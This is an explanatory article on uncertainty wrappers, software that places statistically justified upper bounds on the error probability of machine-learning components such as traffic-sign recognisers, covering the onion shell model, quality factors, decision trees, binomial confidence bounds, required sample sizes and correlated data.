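# Uncertainty wrappers: bounding the error probability of machine-learning components at runtime

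## What an uncertainty wrapper does

An uncertainty wrapper is software that surrounds a trained machine-learning model and gives, for each of the model's outputs, an upper bound on the probability that the output is wrong. For example, a car's camera component might contain a model that reports whether each image shows a stop sign. The wrapper adds a bound to each report, such as "less than 1.7 percent, at a confidence of 99.99 percent", which the rest of the car's software can use to decide whether to rely on the report or to slow down and look again. Engineers call the model inside the wrapper a data-driven model because an algorithm derives its behaviour from example data.

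The approach comes from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern, Germany. Kläs and Sembach proposed the concept and its mathematics in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019), presented at SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety. Their work was part of CrESt, a project on cooperating embedded systems with funding from the German research ministry. Fraunhofer IESE's web page *Artificial Intelligence* lists traffic signs, pedestrian detection and blood cell classification among later applications. *Dirichlet uncertainty wrappers for actionable algorithm accuracy accountability and auditability* (2019) uses the same name for a different method.

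### Why one average error rate says too little

Developers usually test a model on labelled images that were not used to train it, and count the errors. If the model misses 50 stop signs in 10,000 images that each contain one, its error rate is 0.5 percent. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes the naive approach, which is to use this overall rate as the uncertainty of every output.

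Suppose 9,500 of the images come from clear days and 500 from nights with a dirty lens. The model misses 10 signs in the first group, about 0.1 percent, and 40 in the second, which is 8 percent. The overall average of 0.5 percent is sixteen times too low for a car driving at night with a dirty lens. It is almost five times too high on a clear day, so a car relying on it would be needlessly cautious. The average also depends on which images the test team collected. With 1,000 night images instead of 500, the same model's average would have been near 0.9 percent.

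Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, also criticize safety statistics that assume one failure probability for all conditions of use. Their method, which is not a wrapper, divides those conditions into situations such as "rain, low wind, night" and estimates a separate probability for each. They applied it to an object detector trained on road scenes and found that a single global rate hid local weaknesses. It also hid gaps in the data, which is arguably worse, since a good average can rest on almost no night images.

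### What the bound means

A model can fail in more than one way. The stop-sign component can miss a sign, in which case the car may drive into an intersection without stopping, or report a sign where there is none, which makes the car stop for no reason. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines uncertainty as the probability *u* of a specific failure mode, and certainty as 1 − *u*. A value of *u* is meaningful only if the failure mode is named. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) takes the missed stop sign as its failure mode, so it counts errors only among images that contain a stop sign.

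Nobody can observe *u* directly. Forty misses in 500 night images suggest a rate of 8 percent, but the true rate could well be 7 or 10, because another 500 images would have produced a different count. A dependable estimate allows for this variation. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, define it as a justified upper boundary on the uncertainty at a given confidence level. For the night images, the wrapper would report a bound above 8 percent, obtained from a binomial calculation. The bound rises if the developers require more confidence or have fewer images.

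The confidence level describes the procedure that produced the bound. If the developers repeated their data collection many times under the same conditions and computed a new bound each time at a confidence level of 99.99 percent, the bound would fall below the true error rate in at most one of 10,000 repetitions. So in "less than 1.7 percent, at a confidence of 99.99 percent", the first number is an upper bound on the model's error rate, and the second indicates how rarely an unlucky sample would make that bound too low.

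The bound holds for a group of similar cases rather than for each one, so two images in the same group receive the same number even if one is plainly harder than the other. Kläs (2018) points out in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* that no one can check a single estimate against a single outcome, because the model either missed the sign or did not. One can compare stated probabilities with observed errors only over many outputs. The confidence level also covers only random variation in the sample. If the developers gathered their night images on well-lit city streets and the car drives on country roads, the bound may be far too low, even at a high confidence level.

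### The onion shell model

A stop-sign model can err because of model fit, input quality or scope compliance, three causes that Kläs and his colleague Vollmer distinguished in 2018. They called their scheme the "onion shell model" because they drew the causes as layers around a core. Each layer adds uncertainty to what lies inside it.

Model fit is the core source of uncertainty. A learned model only approximates the relation between images and signs because it has a limited number of parameters and training examples. Even on a German road in daylight, with a clean lens, it will occasionally miss a stop sign, perhaps one at an angle rare in the training images. Ordinary testing measures this kind of error, and a better model reduces it.

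The dirty lens at night belongs to the next layer, input quality. The model could recognise the sign in a good picture, but this picture is bad. In their traffic-sign experiments, Groß and colleagues simulated nine such deficits: rain, darkness, haze, natural and artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. Kläs treats input quality as the difference between the error that model fit explains and the error that testers observe in a given situation.

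Scope compliance, the outer layer, concerns the target application scope, meaning the conditions of use for which the developers built and tested the model. Kläs and colleagues give two examples of how a model intended for public streets in Germany can end up outside its scope. The car might cross the border into France, or the German stop sign might be redesigned. Images taken in France may be perfectly sharp, and the model may even work well there. But tests on German roads cannot show how often it errs in France, so the earlier bounds lose their justification.

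Developers partly decide where input quality ends and scope begins. If they include heavy rain in the scope and collect data for it, rain counts as an input-quality issue and the wrapper can bound the model's error probability in it, but if they restrict the scope to dry weather, the same rain puts the model out of scope. A wider scope makes the wrapper useful more often but requires more data.

### One image on its way through the wrapper

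The 2021 book chapter *Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering* explains the parts of a wrapper using the example of a component that reads speed limits. A poster by Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, adds numbers to the example. A car in Germany drives through rain of 7 millimetres per hour, and its camera photographs a sign. The data-driven model receives the picture and reports a speed limit of 50. The wrapper also receives the picture, along with the GPS position and the rain sensor's signal, and processes them on two separate paths.

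On the first path, the *quality model* turns raw signals into quality factors, which are measurable properties of the input or its circumstances that affect how often the machine-learning model errs. Here the factor is the amount of rain. A car without a rain sensor could use a small neural network to detect rain in the picture, an alternative that Gerber and colleagues mention.

The quality factors then go to the *quality impact model*, a decision tree that uses a series of simple conditions to sort cases into groups with similar error rates. One group might contain the cases with more than 5 millimetres of rain and darkness. The developers have already computed an upper bound on the error probability for each group, using labelled cases that they did not use to build the tree. At runtime the wrapper only has to find the right group and look up its bound. The bound covers uncertainty from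 both model fit and input quality, because the developers counted every wrong output in the group, whatever its cause.

The second path deals with scope. A *scope model* extracts scope factors, in this case whether the GPS position lies in Germany. The *scope compliance model* converts them into a probability that the current use is outside the target application scope. Groß and colleagues describe two ways to do this, either checking against fixed boundaries or measuring how closely the current data resemble the development data.

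Finally the wrapper combines the two results. Let *q* be the bound from the tree and *s* the probability of being out of scope. Inside the scope, the model errs with a probability of at most *q*. Outside it nobody has representative data, and Kläs and Sembach make the worst-case assumption that the output there is never correct. The combined bound is therefore

*u* ≤ *q* · (1 − *s*) + *s*.

With *q* at 1.7 percent and *s* at zero, the bound is 1.7 percent, the figure on the poster for the rainy German road. If the scope compliance model put *s* at 0.5 percent, the bound would rise to about 2.2 percent. For the same road without rain, the poster gives less than 0.2 percent. In New York, again without rain, *s* is practically 1 and the bound rises to 100 percent, so the output is worthless as evidence. The model outputs "speed limit 50" in all three cases. These figures illustrate the mechanism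 and should not be read as measurements of a real sign recogniser.

The developers obtain *q* by counting errors in a sample, but they often have no such sample for *s*. Kläs and colleagues, who use the same formula to plan tests before a system goes into service, write that statistics alone are usually not enough to determine the out-of-scope probability, and that experts must estimate it pessimistically enough to match the stated confidence. A confidence of 99.99 percent in the combined bound therefore depends partly on expert judgement.

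### Why a separate component makes the estimate

Gerber and colleagues distinguish two designs. In *in-model* estimation, the data-driven model supplies the uncertainty along with its output. In *outside-model* estimation, a separate component, such as the wrapper, supplies it. Researchers have studied the in-model design more. Many classifiers already produce a score for each possible answer, and users tend to read the score as a probability. Jöckel and colleagues warn that it mostly is not one, and that scores learned from training data tend to be overconfident, meaning that they imply a lower error rate than is later observed. More elaborate in-model methods exist, such as deep ensembles, in which developers train several networks and compare their answers. According to *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), these methods provide no probabilistic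 guarantees either.

One practical argument for the separation is that the wrapper treats the model as a black box. It uses the model's inputs and outputs but doesn't depend on how the model works inside, so a carmaker can wrap a network that it bought from a supplier and cannot retrain. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a project in which the institute and the engineering company IAV fitted a wrapper to an existing AI component.

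Another argument is that some information helps to judge an output but not to produce it. The GPS position is useless for reading a sign in a picture but very useful for deciding whether to trust the reading. Kläs gives a subtler example, the resolution of the image. Low resolution is a good sign that the output may be wrong, but knowing the resolution does not help a model to recognise an object, so many training methods will discard it. A model trained only to give right answers may therefore lose information it would need to judge whether its answers are right.

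That argument is not conclusive, as Kläs himself notes that developers could train one model for both goals at once. They can also correct a model's scores afterwards with fresh data, which removes much of the overconfidence. But such a correction cannot add information from a rain sensor that was never connected to the model.

The remaining argument is that people can read a decision tree. An expert on cameras can check whether its branches make sense. If the tree assigned a lower error rate to heavy rain than to drizzle, she would have good reason to look for a fault in the data. A deep network has no comparable list of conditions to check. However, the sign recogniser inside the wrapper is still opaque, and so is a rain detector that is itself a neural network.

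To build an uncertainty wrapper, developers need labelled cases that represent the whole target application scope, preferably with a record of any rain, dirt or darkness in each.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much of the machine-learning literature divides uncertainty differently. In the usual short definitions, given by Schmerler (2025) in *Trust me, I don't know*, *epistemic* uncertainty is what more data can reduce, and *aleatoric* uncertainty is what more data cannot reduce. If the model misses stop signs at odd angles because it has rarely met any, the uncertainty is epistemic, and more training images would help. If snow covers the whole face of the sign, more training images would not help, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. It is aleatoric only relative to the available inputs, because a map of stop signs would remove it. The layers of the onion do not correspond one to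 one to these two kinds, and the wrapper's bound does not separate them. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2019) explains that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to a system that must decide at once, but many systems can refuse or postpone a decision, and for them it can matter whether more information would help.

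## Choosing the failure mode, the quality factors and the data

In 2020, Kläs and Jöckel published a framework for building uncertainty wrappers, using a pedestrian detector as their example. Developers who follow it define the target application scope, grow the decision tree and compute the bounds. Before growing the tree, they must decide what counts as an error, which conditions the wrapper will observe and where the labelled cases will come from. A poor choice can produce a bound that is mathematically correct but of little use in the car.

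### From the hazard to the failure mode

The failure mode follows from the hazard, the dangerous situation that the system must avoid. In the stop-sign example of Kläs and colleagues, the hazard is a car that crosses an intersection without stopping, so the failure mode is a missed sign. A false report of a sign can also be dangerous if another car follows closely, but it needs its own error count and bound. Safety engineers look for such failures with lists of guidewords, such as "omitted" or "too late".

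Groß and colleagues chose a broader failure mode for their traffic-sign experiments and counted any wrong class as an error, such as a limit of 60 read as 50. Their labels therefore have to give the exact type of every sign, while labels for a missed stop sign only have to state whether the image shows a stop sign.

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 images of traffic signs, 300 of them stop signs. The model assigns the wrong class to 400 images, mostly because it confuses one speed limit with another, and it misses 6 of the 300 stop signs. The error rate is 4 percent for "any wrong class" and 2 percent for "missed stop sign". At a confidence of 99.99 percent, the binomial calculation gives upper bounds of about 4.8 percent for the first and about 7 percent for the second. "Missed stop sign" has the lower error rate but the higher bound because its bound is calculated from only the 300 stop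 sign images, so adding pictures of speed limits would not lower it.

The 7 percent applies to images that contain a stop sign, not to images in which the model reports none. If 3 percent of all images show a stop sign, as in this test set, then at most about 0.2 percent of the "no stop sign" reports are misses. A designer who confuses the two figures is wrong by a factor of about thirty.

A study of a pedestrian detector has to define when a pedestrian counts as missed, because the rectangle that the detector draws around a person rarely matches the true one exactly. Gerber and colleagues accepted a detection as correct if the overlap of the two rectangles was at least a quarter of the area they cover together. A stricter rule would have turned some correct detections into errors and raised the bounds. They also left out pedestrians whose rectangle was less than half inside the picture,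 so their bounds do not cover someone who is just stepping into view.

### Listing the quality factors

A quality factor is useful only if the wrapper can measure it while the car is driving. Published standards help little in finding such factors. Kläs notes that most data-quality models, including the standard ISO/IEC 25012, reflect the viewpoint of a human decision maker and deal mainly with structured data, so they lack measures for images.

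Developers therefore consult the literature and experts on the cameras and the roads. In *Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation* (2019), Jöckel and Kläs sorted the possible defects of a traffic-sign image by where they arise. Darkness, rain, haze, heat shimmer and shadows come from the surroundings. The sign itself may be bent, faded, dirty or covered with stickers. Drops on the lens, motion blur, poor focus and compression errors arise in the camera. For lists that become too long, they suggest ranking the defects by how often each occurs and how much harm the experts expect it to cause.

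The list also depends on the component's exact task. Jöckel and Kläs ignored reflecting surfaces that produce mirror images of signs, because their component only classifies signs that another component has already found. If the component also had to find the signs, reflections would belong on the list. Other applications need different factors. Jöckel and colleagues used the density of similar cells in a blood sample, and a component that receives a series of pictures can use factors drawn from earlier frames.

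### Measuring a factor at runtime

An expert may name rain as a quality factor, but the decision tree needs a value for it in every case. A rain sensor supplies that value independently of the camera and needs no training. However, it adds hardware and wiring, and it detects water on the windscreen, which is not quite the same as rain between the camera and the sign.

Values that the wrapper computes from the image, such as its brightness or the size of the sign in pixels, require only some processing time. They are harder to interpret, because an image may be dark due to night, a tunnel or a badly set camera, and the model may be more accurate in one of these cases than in another.

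A second learned model can detect conditions for which the car has no sensor, such as dirt on the sign. But it needs its own labelled images, and because it uses the same image as the sign recogniser, a steamed-up lens may cause both to make errors at once.

Some factors that are easy to record in a study are hard to measure on the road. Gerber and colleagues generated their images with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and recorded each pedestrian's distance along with the image. A real car has to measure that distance. If its detector misses the pedestrian, the car can't estimate the distance from the detection, so it would need radar or another independent source.

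Wrong measurements do not in themselves invalidate the bound, because the tree groups cases by measured value and the developers count errors within those same groups. Suppose a wrapper has only two groups, "dry" and "rain", and the model makes 40 errors on 8,000 dry images (0.5 percent) and 160 on 2,000 rainy ones (8 percent). If the rain detector misses a tenth of the rainy images, 200 of them, with 16 errors, end up in the "dry" group. That group now has 56 errors in 8,200 images, or 0.68 percent. The wrapper separates the cases a little less well, but the bound is calculated from counts that already include the detector's mistakes.

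The bound is unreliable when the measurements used to compute it differ from those in the car. If the developers sorted the images by perfect weather data from a simulator, they would compute the "dry" bound from an error rate of 0.5 percent, but the rate in the car, with its imperfect detector, would be 0.68 percent. Sensors can also age. If the detector later missed half of the rainy images, the error rate in the "dry" group would rise to 120 in 9,000, or 1.3 percent, but the wrapper would still report the old bound. So the calibration data should contain readings from the same kind of sensor the car will use, and someone has to check that sensor over its lifetime.

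### Training, calibration and test data

The developers need three separate sets of labelled cases. They grow the tree from the training data, compute each group's bound from the calibration data, and check the finished wrapper on the test data.

The training data should cover rare conditions about as well as common ones. If heavy rain makes up 0.5 percent of driving, a representative sample of 10,000 images contains 50 with heavy rain. At an error rate of 8 percent, the model errs on four of them, which is too few for an algorithm to detect that heavy rain is important. Gerber and colleagues therefore varied the simulated weather uniformly in their 1.2 million training cases. Groß and colleagues added each defect to their training images at low, medium and high strength.

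Calibration and test data, by contrast, must match the frequencies of real use, because each group still contains a mixture of conditions. A group for darkness includes clear nights and foggy ones. If half of its calibration images show fog but only one real night in twenty is foggy, the measured error rate will be too high. With too little fog, it will be too low. Gerber and colleagues took the weather for their roughly 400,000 calibration cases and as many test cases from ten years of German observations. Strictly, only the mixture inside each group has to match real use, so once the tree is fixed, developers can collect extra night images to tighten the bound for darkness, as long as those nights are typical.

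Related images must go into the same dataset. The German traffic-sign collection that Groß and colleagues used consists of 1,307 series of images, each taken as a car approaches a sign. They assigned each whole series to a single dataset, because near-identical images in two datasets would make the test too easy. Errors become rarer as the sign grows larger during the approach, so the choice of images affects the error rate. From each calibration and test series, they took ten consecutive images, starting at a random point.

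Even a small share of wrong labels can make a low error rate much harder to demonstrate. Kläs and colleagues consider a developer who wants to show, at a confidence of 99.99 percent, that a model misses at most 0.2 percent of stop signs. With 100,000 test images of stop signs and perfect labels, the model must miss fewer than 149. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the limit falls to fewer than 64. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a miss, and add the share of wrong labels to the bound. This assumption is partly justified because images that confuse the people who label them often confuse the model too. Developers can estimate the share of wrong labels by having several people label the same images and comparing the answers.

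### Realistic defects from weather records and maps

Few teams can photograph enough stop signs in fog, at night, through a dirty lens. This is why developers often need synthetic data for safety validation, according to *A-BDD* (2024), which presents a dataset of synthetic weather and lighting effects for automated driving. Jöckel and Kläs add that most existing datasets are artificially clean. They insert defects into real photographs by computer, with the frequencies and combinations that occur on German roads.

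They begin with a graph of influences. The time affects the weather, the light and the traffic, while the location determines the type of road and whether trees or buildings shade it. Historical records from the Deutscher Wetterdienst, the German weather service, and maps from OpenStreetMap supply probabilities for these influences, such as the chance that the temperature at a given place exceeds 30 degrees at 3 p.m. on a certain day. Experts have to estimate the probabilities for unrecorded factors, such as the amount of dirt on signs.

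To alter a photograph, the program samples a time when people drive, then a place, then weather that fits both. It derives the strength of each defect from this setting. It adds defects on the sign first, then those of the surroundings, then those of the camera, so that a dirty sign reflects less headlight at night and steam on the lens looks darker. It then generates sensor readings with typical errors, such as a GPS position with a standard error of about 8 metres. The wrapper can then sort calibration cases by imperfect readings, as it will have to in the car.

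Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández, in *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software* (2019), explain how they draw seven of the defects. They draw rain, for instance, as streaks whose number, length and thickness depend on the amount of rain, and whose slant depends on the wind and the direction of travel. The program creates new streaks for every image so that a model cannot learn a fixed pattern. Because the photographs contain no depth information, the program uses the size of the sign in the picture as a proxy for its distance. The method could not yet show a bent sign or a branch in front of one.

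Groß and colleagues used a variant of this procedure. They generated 2.7 million realistic settings and applied 28 of them, drawn at random, to each calibration and test series.

### What synthetic defects cannot establish

Testing a model on drawn defects cannot show how often it errs on real ones. Jöckel and Kläs did not establish which strength of drawn rain corresponds to 4 millimetres of rainfall, and they had not yet compared how drawn and natural defects affect a model. Groß and colleagues expect their results to hold for natural images because the drawn defects look very realistic. This is weak evidence, since an image that looks real to a person may still affect a neural network differently from a real one.

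Newer image generators do not remove the problem. *A Qualitative Review of GenAI-Based Methods for Data Generation and Augmentation* (2026) examines such generators for an industrial image-classification task and reports a mismatch between their training data and the objects in the factory. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a method that uses language and image models to alter test images. Human assessors judged 82.7 percent of 100 altered images that a classifier had got wrong to be valid. For the rest, the fault may lie in the altered image. If such images enter the calibration data, they add errors whose cause does not exist on the road.

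Altered copies also add no new signs. The calibration data of Groß and colleagues grew to 329,280 images before they selected the shorter stretches, but all the images came from 392 approaches. If the model performs poorly on a kind of sign that is missing from those approaches, adding synthetic rain will not reveal it. A sensible check is to collect a few hundred real images in one or two of the important conditions and compare the model's error rate on them with its rate on the synthetic ones.

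### When a factor is missing

Suppose the developers did not think of low sun behind the sign. Their tree has a group for dry daylight, and in this group the model errs on 2 percent of the calibration images. In fact the group mixes ordinary cases, with an error rate of 0.5 percent, and cases with low sun, with a rate of 8 percent. If *x* is the share of low-sun cases, then

0.5 · (1 − *x*) + 8 · *x* = 2,

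so *x* = 1.5 / 7.5 = 0.2. With 10,000 calibration images, the group looks like this:

| Cases in the group | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% |
| Low sun behind the sign | 2,000 | 160 | 8% |
| Whole group | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

These figures are the same as for the rain detector above, if it overlooked all the rain. At a confidence of 99.99 percent, the upper bound for the whole group is about 2.6 percent, which is valid because the group's true error rate is 2 percent. Yet for a commuter who drives west every evening, the model's error rate is three times the wrapper's bound for the whole trip. The bound also fails if low sun becomes more frequent, say in winter, and makes up more than 28 percent of the group, because the group's average error rate then rises above 2.6 percent.

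An engineer could notice the problem by looking at the 200 errors, because low sun appears in 160 of them, or 80 percent, but in only 20 percent of all the images. She could also check whether the errors are spread evenly. At a uniform rate of 2 percent, a batch of 100 images should contain about two errors, but here most drives would have one or none per 100, and some evening drives would have eight. Sorting the errors by hour, direction of travel and individual camera would then lead her to the cause, even though none of these is in the tree. The remedy is easy in this case, because the wrapper can calculate the sun's position relative to the car from the time, the GPS position and the direction of travel.

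All these checks depend on the calibration data containing the bad cases. If the test team drove only around midday, the group's error rate would be 0.5 percent, its errors would look evenly spread, and the problem would not be noticed until the cars were on the road.

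## Growing the decision tree and computing the error bounds

The decision tree sorts cases into groups called *leaves*, the end points that a case reaches after a series of yes-or-no conditions.

### Growing the tree

Each training case contains the values of the quality factors and whether the model was right or wrong. The tree learns to separate right outputs from wrong ones, not to recognize stop signs. Groß and colleagues grew their tree with CART, a standard algorithm that tries every factor and every threshold, keeps the split that best separates the two kinds of output, and repeats this within each new group.

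The algorithm compared splits using the Gini index. For a group with error rate *p*, the index is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero if the model is always right or always wrong and highest if it is wrong half the time. Suppose the model missed 1,000 of 10,000 stop signs in the training data, which gives an index of 0.18. Splitting by darkness gives one group of 4,000 images with 800 misses and another of 6,000 with 200. The average index of these groups, weighted by size, is 0.167. Splitting by rain gives one group of 2,000 images with 300 misses and another of 8,000 with 700, and the average only falls to 0.179. The algorithm therefore splits by darkness first.

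Groß and colleagues let their tree grow to a depth of eight, so a case passes through at most eight conditions and the tree has at most 256 leaves. They then pruned it, removing conditions and merging the leaves below them, until every leaf contained at least 200 calibration cases. Jöckel and colleagues, who wrapped networks that identify cell types in blood samples, required 200 cases per leaf for one cell type and 50 for the other three.

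The wrapper needs the error rate in each leaf of the decision tree. An ordinary tree would report the most frequent label, which would be "correct" in almost every leaf because a reasonable model is right more often than wrong. The wrapper cannot use the training data to estimate the error rate, because the algorithm chose the splits to fit that data and rare conditions are overrepresented in it.

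The model's own answer can also serve as a factor. Jöckel and colleagues tried adding it to the list of factors and growing a separate tree for each answer, and both variants gave better estimates than a basic tree without it. Using the answer does not work if the developers count missed stop signs only among images that contain one. Every answer of "no stop sign" is then a miss, so the tree would separate the errors perfectly on those images but be of no help on the road.

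### The bound for one leaf

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) derives the calculation for classifiers in general. It treats each test case as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with an unknown probability. In a wrapper, each leaf has its own unknown probability of error.

Suppose a leaf contains 1,000 calibration cases and the model made no errors on them. If its true error rate were 0.5 percent, it would get all 1,000 right with a probability of 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.67 percent. At a true rate of 0.69 percent, this probability falls to 0.1 percent. Developers who want a confidence of 99.9 percent accept a 0.1 percent risk of having been that lucky, so 0.69 percent is their bound. In general, for *n* cases without an error and a confidence level *CL*, the bound solves (1 − *u*)ⁿ = 1 − *CL*, which gives

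*u* = 1 − (1 − *CL*)^(1/*n*).

At 99.9 percent, this is roughly 6.9 divided by *n*.

If the model made *k* errors, the bound is the value of *u* at which *k* or fewer errors would have a probability of 1 − *CL*:

Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *u*ʲ · (1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 1 − *CL*, with the sum running from *j* = 0 to *k*.

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* cases are errors. For 10 errors in 1,000 cases, a true error rate of 1.5 percent would produce so few errors about 12 percent of the time, and a rate of 2 percent about 1 percent of the time. At an error rate of 2.4 percent, the probability falls to 0.1 percent. Statistics software computes this error rate directly, as the *CL* quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*.

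The bound is below the true error rate only if the sample contains unusually few errors. Whatever the true rate is, the probability of drawing such a sample is less than 1 − *CL*. The developers don't need to know the true rate or anything about how the model works to calculate the bound.

The following tree has four leaves and 3,000 calibration images of stop signs. The counts are invented, and the bounds follow from the formula at 99.9 percent confidence.

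| Leaf | Cases | Misses | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, sign over 100 pixels wide | 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |
| Daylight, sign 40 to 100 pixels wide | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.69% |
| Daylight, sign under 40 pixels wide | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 2.4% |
| Darkness | 800 | 40 | 5% | 7.8% |

The largest signs have a bound five times as high as that of the medium-sized signs, even though they should be the easiest to recognise, because their leaf contains a fifth as many images. A high bound can mean that the model performs badly or that the developers have little data. Anyone judging a wrapper therefore needs the number of cases and errors in each leaf as well as the bound. If the developers merged the first two leaves, the combined leaf would have 1,200 images without a miss and a bound of 0.57 percent.

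### Why the textbook formula fails

Many introductory textbooks use a simpler formula, which places a bell curve around the observed error rate and calculates the curve's width from that rate. If the sample contains no errors, the width is zero, so the upper limit on the error probability is also zero, even with only 20 cases. Langford calls limits that are too optimistic much worse than the formula's opposite fault of giving limits below 0 or above 100 percent.

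The problem persists even in large samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, examined the formula at a stated confidence of 95 percent and a true rate of 0.5 percent. The interval contained the true rate 94.5 percent of the time with 591 cases, but only 79.2 percent of the time with 592. The drop occurs because, when the sample contains exactly one error, the upper limit is 0.5006 percent for 591 cases but 0.4997 percent for 592, which is below the true rate.

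Brown and colleagues recommend several better intervals, but the actual confidence of these intervals can also fall below the stated level, particularly for very low error rates. The binomial calculation above, which goes back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934, always provides at least the stated confidence. It is usually a little too cautious because errors come in whole numbers. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for how much wider these exact intervals are and how many more cases they require.

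The choice of method noticeably changes the bound for a leaf with 1,000 error-free cases. At 99.9 percent confidence, the exact bound is 0.69 percent, while the Jeffreys interval, one of the recommended alternatives, gives about 0.54 percent. If the true error rate were 0.6 percent, there would be a 0.24 percent chance of seeing no errors in 1,000 cases, so the Jeffreys limit would fall below the true rate more often than the 0.1 percent the developers allowed. Kläs and colleagues specify only a "binomial proportion confidence interval", which covers all these methods, so an assessor should ask which one the developers used.

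### How many cases a low bound requires

The formula for error-free samples also gives the smallest number of cases that can support a given bound:

| Desired bound | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence | 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 | 917 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 | 9,206 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 6.9 million | 9.2 million |

Raising the confidence level from 99.9 to 99.99 percent makes an unlucky sample ten times rarer and takes only a third more cases, whereas a bound that is ten times lower takes ten times as many.

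A car that passes ten stop signs a day would need about 1,900 years to collect 6.9 million encounters, and all of them would have to fall into the same leaf. A single miss would raise the number of encounters needed for 99.9 percent confidence to about 9.2 million. If the model misses one sign in 100,000, more data will never justify a bound of one in a million, because the bound approaches the true rate as the sample grows. Testing a single camera model therefore cannot realistically demonstrate the very low failure rates that some safety functions need.

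### Many leaves at once

A confidence of 99.9 percent applies to each leaf separately. The probability that at least one bound is too low is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, a rule known as the *union bound*. With 20 leaves, the sum is 20 times 0.1 percent, or 2 percent, so the developers can claim only 98 percent confidence that all 20 bounds hold. With 256 leaves, the most that a depth of eight allows, that confidence would be 74 percent.

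The remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the leaves. To be 99.9 percent confident in all 20 bounds together, the developers compute each one at 99.995 percent. This raises the bounds as follows:

| Cases in the leaf | Errors | Bound at 99.9% for this leaf alone | Bound at 99.9% for all 20 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.69% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.4% | 2.9% |

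In an error-free leaf, the developers could keep the original bound by collecting 43 percent more cases. This percentage rises slowly with the size of the tree, to about 80 percent for 256 leaves.

The developers need this correction for some claims but not others. If the safety argument concerns an output picked at random from everyday driving, the probability that its bound is too low is at most 0.1 percent even without the correction, averaged over all the calibration samples the developers might have drawn. They need the joint confidence if they claim that every bound in the tree is valid, or if they pick the leaf with the lowest bound and build a function on it. The lowest bound is more likely than the others to come from a sample that happened to contain unusually few errors.

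### What the bound guarantees

The bound "less than 2.4 percent, at a confidence of 99.9 percent" is guaranteed only if the developers fix the model and the tree before they draw the calibration cases, and draw those cases independently of one another from real use. It applies to the model's error rate over all future cases that reach the leaf under the same conditions of use.

The guarantee applies to the average over a leaf, not to a single image, although Kläs and Sembach call their estimates "case-individual". Kläs and colleagues point out that software fails systematically, so the same input in the same state always leads to the same output. The model therefore either always misses the stop sign in a given picture or never does, and the randomness comes from which picture the camera takes. A leaf with an error rate of 1 percent could contain 99 kinds of picture that the model always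 gets right and one equally common kind that it always gets wrong.

The bound also does not limit the number of errors on a particular trip. If the true error rate in a leaf were exactly 2.4 percent, the bound would be correct, but nearly half of all batches of 1,000 images would still contain more than 24 errors.

Averaging over leaves also makes the bound jump abruptly. In the small tree above, the bound is 0.69 percent for a sign 41 pixels wide and 2.4 percent for one 39 pixels wide, although the two pictures are almost equally hard. Gerber and colleagues, who tested smoother alternatives to the tree, note that such jumps can be unintuitive but do not invalidate the statistics. The tree's guarantee applies only within the target application scope. It also differs in kind from that of conformal prediction, which, as Jöckel and colleagues explain, supplies a set of answers that contains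 the right one with a given probability.

### Correlated cases

Langford's theory assumes that examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, and he describes this as its only assumption that nobody can verify. In his example of a rain forecast, consecutive days tend to have similar weather, so they are not really independent tests of the forecast. Days far apart come closer to being independent.

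The same problem arises when a camera takes ten pictures of one stop sign. If a branch hides half the sign, the model may miss it in all ten. The binomial formula treats these as ten independent pieces of evidence, and it does the same with ten correct outputs for an easy sign, so the bound is too low too often. Groß and colleagues observed that errors within a series of images depend strongly on one another, because the surroundings hardly change from one image to the next.

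Survey statisticians estimate the loss with a rule of thumb. If the cases come in clusters of *m* and the correlation within a cluster is *ρ*, then *n* cases are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*)

independent ones. For 100 approaches with ten images each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 images are worth about 182. If the model made no errors on them, the bound at 99.9 percent rises from 0.69 to about 3.7 percent. A safer method, which needs no estimate of the correlation, is to draw one image at random from each approach. That leaves 100 cases and a bound of 6.7 percent.

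The effect can be large in published work. Groß and colleagues report a lowest bound of 0.72 percent at 99.9 percent confidence, which applied to 65.9 percent of their cases. But their roughly 110,000 calibration images were altered copies from only 392 approaches. In the extreme case, the predictions for each approach would be either all right or all wrong. The data would then amount to 392 cases, and the bound could not be below 1.7 percent even with no errors. The altered copies differ in weather and lighting, so the real effect is probably smaller, but the binomial formula cannot be used to calculate how much smaller.

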